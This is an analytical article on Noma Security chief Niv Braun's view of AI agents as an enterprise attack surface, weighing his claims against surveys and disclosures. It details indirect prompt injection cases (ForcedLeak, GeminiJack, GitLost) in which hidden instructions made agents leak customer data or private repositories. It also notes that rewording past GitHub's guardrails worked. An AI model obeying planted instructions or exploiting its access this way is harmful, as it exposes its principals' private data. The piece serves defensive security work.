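# Niv Braun on autonomous AI agents as a new enterprise attack surface

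## Who Niv Braun is and why he separates agents from chatbots

Niv Braun is the co-founder and chief executive of Noma Security, which sells security software for AI systems. He argues that AI agents expose companies to attack in ways that existing security products cannot handle. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, data and often memory to choose and carry out actions towards a goal. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can enter or influence it. Braun says agents enlarge a company's attack surface far more than chatbots do.

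Braun was a security manager in Unit 8200, the elite cyber unit of Israeli military intelligence, and then led the security products business unit at the technology company Verint, according to *Niv Braun*, a short biography from the security training organisation SANS. He is also a core member of the OWASP AI Exchange, a group within the non-profit OWASP that writes shared guidance on AI security. He met Alon Tron in Unit 8200, and the two founded the security company Noma in 2023, with Tron as chief technology officer. CTech's *Noma Security raises $100 million to defend against AI agent vulnerabilities* reported that by the summer of 2025 the company had 40 employees and had raised $132 million. Braun has a direct commercial interest in his argument that AI agents are a new attack surface, because Noma can sell more if more security chiefs accept it. Noma also sponsored some of the broadcasts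 and articles that present this argument.

### From a request to a changed record

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support agent to send a parcel to a new address. The program around the language model puts the message into a prompt, along with the shop's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model first outputs a tool call, which is a request to run a function, written as a short piece of structured text. It names a tool, such as an order lookup, and includes the customer's email address. The program runs the lookup with credentials the shop issued to it and adds the result to the prompt. The model now has the order number and outputs a second tool call to change the delivery address. The program runs this call too, which updates the record in the shop's database. The model then writes the customer a reply.

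In an agent, as in a chatbot, the model turns text into more text, but the program around an agent's model treats some of that text as commands. Developers can write each connection to a tool by hand or use an MCP server, a program that offers tools and data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. MCP servers make it quick to give an agent new abilities, and each server adds to what the agent can access.

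Braun drew his contrast most plainly in an interview with the journalist Vishwa Pandagle in *AI Observability*. He said a chatbot that answers questions is manageable, while an agent that can query a database, send email or call outside services is "a completely different risk surface". He gave two reasons. First, when a model's output runs automatically, no person checks it beforehand, so every mistake and every manipulation by an attacker has real consequences. Second, companies bought their security tools for fixed infrastructure and for deterministic code, which gives the same output each time for the same input.

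The point about consequences is hard to dispute. An agent that gets an address wrong ships the parcel to a stranger, while a chatbot making the same mistake misinforms a customer. But "completely different" is probably too strong, because many assistants fall between the two. They search company documents before answering and change nothing, yet they can still show an employee a salary file. Braun worries about this case in the same interview.

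He had also made a more modest claim earlier, one that is easier to defend. On the *Data Driven* podcast of 14 January 2025, transcribed in Metacast's *Niv Braun on AI Security Measures and Emerging Threats* (2025), he said he expected attacks on agents to begin much as attacks on chatbots do, often with prompt injection (text that inserts an attacker's instructions), but to do far more damage. When the host brought up a chatbot that a user had talked into offering a Chevy Tahoe for one dollar, Braun replied that an agent could place the order and send the car.

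Some organizations also still have people check agents' work. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Only 13% reported fully autonomous agents, while 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones, and 24% kept a person involved in most tasks. Braun's description fits the first group and the second group's low-risk tasks.

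### Three kinds of agent

Noma divides agents into three kinds, mostly according to who builds them. The scheme comes from unsigned company material and not from Braun himself. Noma's *The Agents are Coming* (2025), a sponsored article for the Black Hat security conference, sets it out:

- Business agents run on no-code platforms, where staff assemble them without programming. Microsoft Copilot Studio is one such platform. A personnel department might use it to make an agent that answers questions about leave and files the requests.
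- Application agents are part of a company's own software. Engineers build them with frameworks such as LangChain, a library of ready-made code for connecting models to tools. The shop's support agent would belong here.
- Coding agents, such as GitHub Copilot, help developers write software.

The division matters mainly for finding agents. A security team would look for the first kind in the settings of a service the company rents, for the second in its code and cloud accounts, and for the third on developers' machines. In a later description of itself, in CTech's *Noma*, Noma groups AI by location: agents in the cloud, agents in low-code builders, and AI on the "endpoint", meaning laptops and other user devices.

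In the Black Hat article, Noma ties an agent's risk to its autonomy, the harm its tools can do, the sensitivity of the data it reaches and the safeguards around it, among other factors. By that measure, a business agent that can pay invoices poses more risk than a coding agent confined to a test project, even though the coding agent looks like the more technical threat.

### From the data lifecycle to agents

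Braun did not sell protection for AI agents at first. Noma came out of stealth on 31 October 2024 with a platform for the "Data & AI Lifecycle", the whole path from collecting training data to running a finished model. In its launch announcement, Noma (2024) listed badly configured data pipelines, unscanned code, sensitive training data, malicious open-source models and prompt injection, but not AI agents. The word "agents" appears once, in an older sense, for small monitoring programs that customers would not have to install.

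Braun gave similar explanations at the time. In SecurityWeek's *Noma Security Raises $32 Million to Safeguard Gen-AI Applications*, he said that data scientists keep their code in different places from software developers, so nobody scans it. He also pointed out that a generative model can give three different responses to the same input, and he later used almost the same observation in his argument about agents. A Techstrong TV interview on 12 November 2024 was again about the data and AI lifecycle.

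The two recordings from January 2025 fall in between. Most of the *Data Driven* conversation concerned data scientists' notebooks (files that mix code with its results), company data used in training, and models from Hugging Face, a public repository where Noma had by then detected almost 100 backdoored or malicious models. The host brought up agents. Braun answered that the very big breaches would come from agents, and later added that businesses had not yet found many uses for generative AI and that agents would open up more. Two weeks later, on 28 January, he appeared in Security Weekly's *Security the AI SDLC* (2025), a segment sponsored by Noma. The programme's summary describes its theme as the "boring, but important" software security problems that engineers have handled for decades.

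By mid-2025, Noma was focusing on agents. In June, The Hacker News (2025) reported a flaw that Noma had named AgentSmith in LangSmith, a platform for developing and testing applications that use language models. An attacker could publish an agent there with a malicious proxy server already configured, and anyone who adopted it risked exposing prompts and access keys. LangSmith's maker has since fixed the flaw, which was rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. When Noma announced its $100 million funding round on 31 July, Braun said that agent adoption was "exploding" among customers (SiliconANGLE, *AI security startup Noma Security closes $100M funding round*, 2025). Noma released a product for securing agents on 6 August, and Braun said in the press release that most organisations could not see the agents already at work in their operations (reposted by Seals, *Noma Security Launches Industry’s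 First Comprehensive AI Agent Security Solution*, 2025). When Noma released a tool for mapping the harm that one compromised agent could cause, he described security teams as "flying blind" (Ynetnews, *As AI agents gain autonomy, new security risks emerge across enterprises*).

Braun may have shifted his focus to agents for marketing reasons, since customers were buying them by then, or because companies' systems had changed. CTech cited UBS Research as finding that 53% of surveyed organisations planned to adopt agentic AI by 2026, which is consistent with both explanations. The January 2025 podcast is slight evidence for the second, because Braun was already expecting the worst breaches to come from agents almost seven months before Noma launched a product dedicated to them.

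His remedy hardly changed. On that podcast he recommended an AI bill of materials, a list of every model a company uses and the data behind each one. He drew the lesson from Log4j, a widely used piece of software that turned out to have a critical flaw. Many organisations spent most of their time working out where they used it. SiliconANGLE's *Israeli AI security startup Noma launches with $32M* (2024) reported that Noma's first platform included an automatic inventory of AI assets. In the later version of his argument, the list includes agents as well as models.

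### Discovery as the first gap

Braun told Pandagle that discovery is usually the first gap when companies deploy AI assistants. Teams connect assistants to internal systems, and nobody keeps a central inventory of what is running, what data it can reach or what it can do. The other defences depend on that inventory, because a security team can't reduce the permissions or monitor the behaviour of an agent it doesn't know exists.

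A shadow agent is one that runs in a company without the security team's knowledge. The name follows "shadow IT", the older problem of staff signing up for software without approval, and Braun considers shadow agents harder to find. When a department buys an unapproved online service, its computers start connecting to an unfamiliar address, and the company's network logs record it. Braun said agents do not show up in network traffic in the same way. He did not explain why, but at least two of Noma's three kinds of agent can work without connecting to an unfamiliar address. A business agent made in Copilot Studio runs inside a Microsoft service that the company may already use. A coding agent can start an MCP server on the same laptop and exchange messages with it without using the network. If a coding agent sends prompts to an outside model provider, the logs record the connection, but not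 which local files the agent opened or which tools it has.

Independent figures on agent inventories are hard to find because the companies that fund the surveys tend to sell related security products. Token Security, a vendor of agent security products, funded the January 2026 survey of 418 professionals and helped write the questions. In that survey, 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% expressed high confidence in their visibility into their agents. If both percentages cover all respondents, at least half were confident and had discovered unknown agents within the year. The Cloud Security Alliance presented the 82% as organisations that have unknown agents running now, but respondents were reporting agents they had already discovered. A company with good discovery tools might even report more such discoveries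 than a company that never looks.

Strata, which sells identity software, commissioned a second Cloud Security Alliance survey that asked directly about inventories. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports the following answers.

| State of the agent registry | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Real-time registry | 21% |
| Records, but not in real time | 32% |
| Plan to build one within a year | 32% |
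| None | 8% |
| Unsure | 9% |

So about half keep some kind of record, which makes Braun's "no central inventory" too broad. His criticism is better supported when applied to the quality of those records. Only a fifth have a list that keeps up with what is running, and the Cloud Security Alliance describes the existing records as a patchwork spread over custom databases, identity systems and internal service registries.

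Okta, another identity vendor, surveyed more than 300 security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access and what they had authority to do. Okta's test was stricter than a general sense of visibility, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 68% in the Token survey. In November 2026, Riley (2026) covered similar findings about agents in the cloud, from another security vendor, in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*. The surveys point in the same direction, but they all rely on self-reports, and none of the sponsors had a reason to want reassuring results.

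Braun also told Pandagle that he thinks companies have the least visibility into three areas. The first is developers' laptops, where coding agents and MCP servers run and security teams do not know what they connect to. The second is the supply chain, meaning models from public registries and third-party toolsets, which most companies have no systematic way to evaluate. The third is agents that call other agents, which he described as almost entirely unmonitored.

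The Token survey supports the first of these only in part. Respondents said that shadow agents most often emerged in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Developer-created workflows and ordinary business software with built-in automation were at 40% each. Developers' work is therefore one source among several, and a security team that searched only laptops would miss much of the problem. The figures are inconclusive because they count only agents that somebody found, so they may understate the number in places where nobody looked. Braun expects the next serious incidents to come from agents that call other agents, but he offered no data to support this forecast.

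## How untrusted data redirects an agent

An attacker can misuse an agent even if the company has listed and approved it, because the agent acts on text that outsiders can write. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a document or an email, and the agent follows them. The attack is indirect because the attacker doesn't have to talk to the agent, unlike the user who talked a chatbot into offering a cheap Chevy Tahoe.

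Suppose the online shop's support agent also summarises product reviews and posts public replies to them. The program builds a prompt from the shop's standing instructions, the list of tools and the latest reviews. One review ends with a request to look up recent orders and put the customers' addresses in the reply. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of text. Developers can mark where the reviews begin and end, and train the model to prioritise the standing instructions, but the model learns this only as a tendency and the program doesn't enforce it. If the model treats the attacker's request as part of its task, it outputs a tool call for the orders, and the program runs the call with the shop's credentials. The agent then posts the addresses in its public reply, where the attacker can read them without access to the order database.

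Braun told Pandagle to think of this as "social engineering for AI". Social engineering means tricking people into breaking security rules, as when a caller pretends to be from the IT department and asks for a password. The comparison fits because the attacker needs a plausible message rather than a flaw in the code. It is less helpful as a guide to defence. Companies train staff to call back and check who is asking, and an employee who gets ten odd requests in a row will probably report them, but an attacker can often try many wordings on a model until one works.

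### Poisoned documents and unchecked queries

Many assistants search a knowledge base, a collection of company documents, before they answer, and add passages that match the question to the prompt. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Braun warned that attackers can poison such a collection with documents whose hidden instructions change how the model responds. Attackers only need a way to add a document, and in some companies anyone can do that by sending an email. The document can sit unnoticed for months until an employee asks a question that matches it.

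Braun warns about model output that runs automatically, and his examples are agents that execute code and model-written queries that allow SQL injection. Most company databases use SQL. In the older form of the attack, someone types part of a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written website runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

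That separation doesn't help when a model writes the whole command. An employee might ask for last month's refunds, and one refund note might contain an attacker's request for every customer's bank details. If the model writes a query for those details, the database runs it because it is a valid command from an authorised account. A person who read the query first could stop it, but even organisations that review riskier tasks may not think to review every kind of output. In two of the three disclosures below, the damaging output was a link to an image.

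### ForcedLeak: customer records and a five-dollar domain

Noma's research group, Noma Labs, reported a flaw called ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. It affected any organisation that used both Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, and Web-to-Lead, a feature that saves enquiries from a contact form on a company's website as sales leads. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.4 out of 10 and describes the attack.

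The attacker filled in the public form and hid instructions in its description field. Later, an employee made an ordinary request for Agentforce to process the lead. The agent treated the description as part of its instructions and carried out both the employee's request and the attacker's. This is harder to notice than what Braun described to Pandagle, where a model follows the attacker's instructions "instead of the developer's", because the employee still gets an answer. The agent could query the company's customer database, which the attacker could not, and it retrieved sensitive information about leads.

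The data left in a request for an image. To display an image, a computer requests it from a web address, which can carry extra text that whoever runs the server can read. Salesforce had a list of approved addresses to block requests to any others, but one domain on the list had expired, and the researchers bought it for about $5.

Salesforce took back control of the domain and blocked its agents from sending output to any address not on a trusted list. According to *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*, a page on the news aggregator Particle.news, the block was in place by 8 September, and Noma published the details on 25 September. These changes closed this route for leaking data but left the model as easy to mislead as before. Salesforce described the list as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection",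 so it was planning for more injections to succeed.

### GeminiJack and Braun's claim of account takeover

Noma found GeminiJack in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day. The flaw was in Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant tools for companies, and Vertex AI Search, a platform for building search systems. It is an example of the poisoned knowledge base Braun describes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* explains the steps of the attack.

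An attacker shared a Google document, sent an email or created a calendar event containing hidden instructions. When an employee ran a routine search, Gemini retrieved the attacker's text along with the company's own and treated the instructions as valid. It searched the company's data for sensitive terms and put the results into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser loaded the image, it sent the data to the attacker's server. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that, according to the researchers, an attacker could have stolen emails, calendars and documents this way. Noma calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click on anything malicious.

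Gemini searched only sources that the company had authorised. A permission check on each document would not necessarily have stopped the leak, because the employee may have been allowed to see the results. Gemini changed no records and ran no code in this attack, so it was working as an assistant, which falls between Braun's chatbots and agents.

Google confirmed in August 2025 that it had received the report, and worked with Noma on a fix. The fix changed how both products interact with their retrieval and indexing systems and completely separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise. Noma published its account on 8 December, after the changes. It had called the flaw an architectural weakness, and the scale of Google's fix supports that description.

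Braun described a Gemini flaw to Pandagle in stronger terms, saying Noma had found a zero-click vulnerability with which an attacker "could take over an account" by sending a message containing a hidden instruction. He did not name the flaw. It sounds like GeminiJack, which is also a zero-click flaw that Noma found in a Gemini product and that an attacker could exploit with a message. But Braun said the victims "just opened something", whereas GeminiJack started when an employee ran a search, so he may have meant a different flaw.

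If he meant GeminiJack, he overstated what the attacker could do. Someone who takes over an account can usually log in as its owner, send messages in the owner's name and perhaps lock the owner out. The published reports on GeminiJack describe only an attacker who could make Gemini search a company's files and send out what it found. That data theft is serious, and for a company with sensitive files it might even be worse than losing one account.

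### GitLost: a public request and a private repository

GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories. In February 2026 it released a preview of Agentic Workflows, which let a team describe an automated task in plain English and have an agent carry it out. The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude or GitHub Copilot. On 6 July, Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, described in *GitLost* how to make such an agent publish private files. The attack starts with an issue, a post that people use to report bugs or request changes. Outsiders can usually open one on a public repository.

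The workflow in Noma's test started when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body, could post a comment in response, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. Once an automation had assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README file, a project's introductory page, from a public repository and a private one, and posted both in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the researchers had also targeted a third repository, which had no README.

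GitHub's guardrails against this kind of leak blocked some attempts. The researchers kept changing the wording until adding one linking word led the model to reframe its answer instead of refusing. Few human employees would give away a file because of a linking word, so this is another way the attack differs from social engineering.

Levi told CTech that GitLost best represents what the team is trying to uncover. Earlier research on prompt injection often concerned what a model outputs, but Levi is more interested in what it does with permissions the attacker lacks. An agent with such permissions can become a "bridge" across a security boundary. Levi said attackers may not need a company's credentials, because sometimes "they only need influence over something your trusted agent will consume."

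GitLost supports that formulation well, but it is weaker evidence about GitHub's customers in general. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the agent as misconfigured. The leak required a workflow that could read private repositories, take input from strangers and post in public. A team might well want that combination, for instance to let an agent check related code when answering a bug report, but a workflow with access to only its own repository would have had nothing private to leak.

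GitHub had foreseen much of the danger. In March, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warned that an agent under an attacker's influence could put secrets into public comments. It described safeguards that give agents read-only access by default and send any change they propose to a separate stage. That stage allows only the kinds of change the workflow's author has listed, limits their number, and removes secrets such as access keys. When the feature entered public preview in June, GitHub (2026) also listed rules that filter the content agents can access.

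Most of these safeguards would have done little to stop GitLost. The agent only needed to read the private file, the workflow's author had allowed comments, and a README is ordinary text with no access key in it. The March post promised a more relevant control in the coming months, policies that would depend on whether a repository was public or private.

GitHub knew that Noma was going to publish. Noma had suggested a note in GitHub's documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. In July, The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that there was no code fix and that GitHub had neither added the note nor replied to questions from the technology site The Register. GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October. By then, according to Rojas's *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (2026), agents could run in enclaves, isolated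 environments designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. Rojas does not link the enclaves to GitLost. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reported that the read-only defaults and separate write stage do not cover custom jobs or direct write permissions, so a team's protection still depends on how it sets up each workflow.

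### How common the weakness is, and whether criminals use it

Noma has reported similar weaknesses in other developer tools. In DockerDash, Docker's AI assistant read the instructions in a software package's metadata. In ContextCrush, the instructions reached coding agents through Context7, an MCP server that supplies programming documentation.

Aim Labs, another AI security research group, had earlier found a flaw called EchoLeak in a Microsoft product. Its head, Itay Ravia, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak. He called such flaws "endemic" to agents that use retrieval. Aim Labs's interests are close to Noma's because both work in AI security, but the two groups found working attacks on products from different vendors.

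ForcedLeak, GeminiJack and GitLost were researchers' demonstrations. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, wrote in September that nobody had confirmed any real-world exploitation of GitLost. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* says that attackers "could have" exploited GeminiJack, and The Hacker News describes what attackers could have done with ForcedLeak but mentions no criminal use. This is weak evidence that no one used them, because a company might not notice a leak that looks like a browser loading an image.

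*GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* cites an April 2026 report by the security company Forcepoint, whose analysts found ten indirect prompt injections on the open web. Mayur Sewani of Forcepoint concluded that attackers were actively using the method. The ten examples show that people are planting instructions for agents to find, but not how often agents obey them or how much anyone has lost.

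### Prospects for a complete fix

Noma compares prompt injection to SQL injection, describing it as a class of flaw that calls for systematic defences. The comparison may be too hopeful, because developers can separate commands from data in a database query but have no equivalent way to do this in a prompt. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 guidance that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

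GitHub took a similar position in its March 2026 post, writing that agents "cannot be trusted by default", especially when they handle untrusted input. It designed its workflows assuming that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. It did not say that better models would remove the problem. According to Noma's unsigned company description in CTech, the weakness can't be patched like a bug and has to be contained. Noma has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells containment, but GitHub had a commercial reason to sound reassuring about its own product and still planned for agents to be compromised.

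Better training can make injections fail more often, which helps somewhat against an attacker who gets only one try. The software developer Simon Willison argues that this is not enough for security, where "99% is a failing grade", because a determined attacker will find the remaining 1%. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. He argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three, and that the ability to send information out is generally the easiest to remove.

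Salesforce blocked a way for data to leave when it enforced its list of trusted addresses. That is harder in a workflow like the one in GitLost, where data left through a public comment and commenting was the agent's job. A team that wants its agent to answer strangers in public has to keep both the untrusted input and the public replies, so it can only remove the agent's access to private data.

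## Whose authority an agent uses and how far it reaches

Most companies routinely limit what software can access. For example, a program that prints a shop's invoices each night logs in to the order database with its own account. Security teams call an account or credential that software uses a non-human identity. They try to apply least privilege to it, which means giving it only the access its task needs. The invoice program only needs to read orders. Its developers can tell this from the code, and the need doesn't change from day to day.

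Such a list is harder to draw up for an agent, which chooses its steps as it works. Neha Duggal of the security company P0 Security told TechFinitive that a service account usually has a defined function, while agents interpret instructions and pick their own tools. An agent may use its own identity, a service account, or the permissions of the person who invoked it. If three agents share one account and one of them changes a delivery address, the database log may not show which agent made the change or who asked for it.

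Habit, training and fear of losing their jobs usually restrain people who have too much access. In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, written for the World Economic Forum, Duet (2026) argues that agents lack such implicit limits, so the organisation has to impose them. She proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile that explicitly sets out an agent's permissions.

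Braun told Pandagle that a model "has no concept of access controls" and works with whatever it retrieves. Suppose an employee asks a company assistant about pay, and the assistant searches with an account that can open every file. The search may add a director's salary letter to the prompt, and nothing in the text forces the model to keep it out of the answer. Braun is right about the model, but the program around it can check the employee's permissions before adding the letter. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends this kind of check, with the database or service deciding whether to allow a request regardless of the model's output.

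Braun also told Pandagle that companies set an agent's permissions once, at deployment, and never revisit them, so agents have far more access than they need. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* describes teams that grant broad credentials during development and never reduce them. Neither Braun nor Okta counted how many companies do this, and both sell remedies for it. Vakulov (2026), in *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems*, repeats a claim that 90% of agents have broader permissions than they need, but does not name the report it comes from. It is also unclear how anyone would measure what an agent needs when its steps vary from task to task.

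Neglected permissions are an old problem with service accounts, but they matter more with agents. If the invoice program could delete orders, that permission would probably sit unused until someone stole the credential or changed the code. If the shop's support agent could delete orders, a sentence in a customer's message might trigger a deletion. When Noma launched its Agent Access Control product in June 2026, Braun said a malicious input can coerce an agent "into misusing authorization it was legitimately granted", according to Help Net Security's *Noma brings visibility and access governance to AI agents and MCP servers*.

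That product gives each agent its own identity instead of shared credentials. OpenAI similarly advises companies to distinguish the responsible user from the agent and the task. One security chief told CTech that every agent at the company has its own identity and short-lived credentials, so revoking the identity stops the agent. Separate identities make actions traceable and agents easy to switch off, but an agent with a separate identity can still have too much access.

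### What "Lethal by Design" counted

In a May 2026 white paper, *Lethal by Design*, Noma tried to measure how much agents can do. Its researchers checked hundreds of popular MCP servers and Skills for eight categories of risky capability, including running arbitrary code, changing data, taking in untrusted input, reading sensitive data and communicating externally. A Skill is a set of written instructions loaded into an agent's context to tell it how to do a task.

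The main figures come from Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* and Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing*. They measure different things but are easy to confuse.

| What Noma counted | Share with the feature |
|---|---|
| MCP servers in organisations that have high-risk capabilities | 76% |
| Popular MCP servers that allow arbitrary code execution | About 25% |
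| MCP servers that can change state or data | 60% |
| Skills that can change state or data | 57% |
| Popular Skills with at least one risky characteristic | 62% |

The 76% refers to servers that organisations have connected, while the 25% refers to popular servers, whether or not a given company uses them. Both figures measure how common risky capabilities are, not how common flaws are. By this measure, an email server that can send email has a risky capability, even though it needs that capability to be useful.

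The 60% and 57% don't establish Security Boulevard's conclusion that most agents in companies can cause irreversible damage. Noma counted servers and Skills, not agents, and many data changes, such as adding a calendar entry, are easy to undo. But one agent often uses several servers, so the share of agents that can change something might be even higher than 60%.

More worryingly, half of the MCP servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted input and reach sensitive data. An agent connected to just one server that does all three has every part of Willison's lethal trifecta.

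*The Supply Chain Under Every AI Agent*, from the rival vendor Straiker, tracks more than 17,651 MCP servers, a larger sample than Noma's, and classes 28.6% of their tools as "dangerous by design". That figure isn't directly comparable with Noma's one in four, because Straiker's is a share of tools and Noma's is a share of servers, and one server can offer dozens of tools. The two counts agree only that dangerous functions are common.

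### Tracing what a Skill did

Noma's white paper distinguishes MCP servers from Skills. When an agent calls a tool on an MCP server, the company can record what the agent sent and what came back, whereas a Skill is text for the model to interpret. According to O'Reilly, an agent reads only each Skill's name and description at the start of a session and loads the full instructions when it activates the Skill.

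Suppose a Skill for closing support tickets includes an instruction to delete unneeded attachments, and the agent deletes a signed contract. The logs can show that the Skill loaded and that the agent deleted the file, but not whether the model was following the Skill, had misunderstood the customer, or was obeying an instruction hidden in the contract. Noma concludes that most organisations have governed only the half of the problem they can observe.

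The distinction between Skills and MCP servers is less clear than that. OWASP's draft list of the ten main risks with Skills recommends logging actions such as the deletion. Skills may also contain scripts, which a security team can scan like any other code. An MCP server can return text that misleads a model just as a Skill can, as in ContextCrush. A log of the server's responses would contain the harmful instructions, but investigators would still have to infer that those instructions caused what the agent did next. Whenever text influenced an agent's action, the cause is hard to prove, wherever the text came from.

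Noma acknowledges that a Skill is more likely than an MCP server to stay as it was when a team reviewed it, because Skills are usually static files that someone has to update by hand. Many companies set their MCP servers to fetch the latest version each time an agent loads them, so a server's maker, or someone who has taken over the maker's account, can replace a harmless version with a malicious one after a company has approved it. Noma recommends keeping each MCP server on a fixed version and reading the text of each Skill before use.

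### Capabilities, autonomy and permissions

Since no team can check every Skill and document for hidden instructions, Noma suggests limiting what an agent can do if it follows them. Its framework, No Excessive CAP, limits an agent's capabilities (the tools and Skills it has), autonomy (how much it does without a person's approval) and permissions (the access rights of the identity it runs under).

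Noma's framework builds openly on Excessive Agency, an entry in OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models. OWASP had already traced the problem to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy, so Noma mostly renamed the first and added advice. Noma's questions about permissions are useful for an audit: whether the agent has a shared identity or one for each user, whether its credentials fit the task or come from a wider role, and whether they expire.

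The OWASP GenAI Security Project gives the example of a personal assistant that summarises email. An attacker sends an email instructing it to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. The attack fails if the assistant's mail tool has no send function, if the assistant logs in with a read-only credential, or if the user has to press "send" on each message.

In Noma's account, harm is roughly the product of an agent's capabilities, autonomy and permissions, so limiting any one of them reduces the effect of the others. An agent with broad tools is manageable if a person approves every step, and the worst case is an agent with high levels of all three. A team can therefore choose the least burdensome limit. The multiplication is only a way of thinking, since nobody has units for autonomy. It also assumes that each limit works as intended, and a person who approves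 everything without reading it provides almost no limit.

Noma advises that a read-only agent can run with less supervision. This still calls for caution, because the GeminiJack vulnerability could have made Gemini leak a company's email without changing any records. A read-only agent is safer if it also can't send data out through its answers.

Real incidents seem to support the focus on limits. The 2026 edition of the list moved Excessive Agency from sixth place to third, and OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) reported that contributors had tested their ranking against thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection stayed first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach public databases because teams work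 hard to prevent them. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that such attacks are still rare, and the counts can't show which is right. Limiting an agent's power is worthwhile either way, because it also reduces the harm from the agent's mistakes.

### Braun's customer support agent

When Noma launched its Agentic Risk Map, Braun gave the example of a "seemingly harmless" customer support agent. If an attacker compromised it, he said, it could transfer money, leak sensitive data and send malicious emails to customers or employees. The attacker would use the emails for lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised system into others. An agent's blast radius is everything an attacker could harm by compromising it.

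The example does not specify how a support agent could transfer money. It might have a payment tool or be able to call another agent that has one. The Agentic Risk Map is designed to find such indirect routes. According to Digital IT News' *Noma Security Debuts Agentic Risk Map for AI Agent Security*, it maps connections between agents, the tools and MCP servers they can use, and chains of permissions, so that a team can estimate the blast radius before deployment. *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a comparable technique for systems that combine the parts of the lethal trifecta.

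Suppose the online shop's agent can query the customer database, pay any account and email anyone. An attacker sends it a complaint with hidden instructions to do everything Braun lists.

The shop could start by limiting what the agent can do. Its engineers replace the payment tool with one that only refunds an order to the card that paid for it, and the email tool with one that only replies to the person who wrote in. The agent can no longer send money to a stranger's account or a malicious email to staff. It can still leak data, because the attacker is the person who wrote in and receives the reply. The engineers must build and maintain these tools, and an employee must handle every case they don't cover, such as a customer whose card has expired.

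To stop the leak, the shop could limit the agent's permissions. For each conversation, the agent would get a short-lived credential that opens only the logged-in customer's records, so the attacker could obtain only their own order history. But customers would have to log in before they get help, and the agent could no longer compare complaints from different customers to spot a faulty batch of kettles.

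Credentials tied to a user protect less when the user is an employee. In ForcedLeak, if the employee was allowed to see all the sales leads, an agent restricted to that employee's permissions could still have leaked them. Restricting the agent to the one lead the employee had asked about would have helped much more.

Finally, the shop could reduce autonomy by having a person approve every refund and email. In principle this stops all three harms, including a refund to the attacker's own card for goods the attacker keeps. But if the shop gets 2,000 refund requests a day and each takes a minute to check, that adds up to about 33 hours a day, more than four people's full-time work. So the shop would probably review only refunds above a certain amount. Noma's white paper describes a fraud that could stay below such a threshold, in which an insider alters an agent's long-term memory so that the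 agent makes small recurring transfers that look routine.

Approvals also become less reliable with repetition. In Okta's *AI agents are the new insider threat*, Instacart's security chief describes users who keep saying yes without reading the request and eventually tell the agent to stop asking. The shop would probably benefit more from narrow tools and credentials for each customer, which still work when staff are tired and leave fewer actions that need approval.

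### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta proposed a simpler test in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property includes changing state, so it also covers an agent that does damage without sending anything out.

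The shop's support agent has all three properties. Its job requires it to read strangers' messages, but the shop could take away its customer records and let it answer only general questions, or let it draft replies and refunds for staff to approve. A developer can apply Meta's rule in a few minutes, whereas No Excessive CAP gives more detailed advice but doesn't define when an agent is limited enough. However, Meta's rule treats an agent that can issue a one-pound voucher the same as one that can empty a bank account, since both change state. Noma's emphasis on blast radius is an improvement here.

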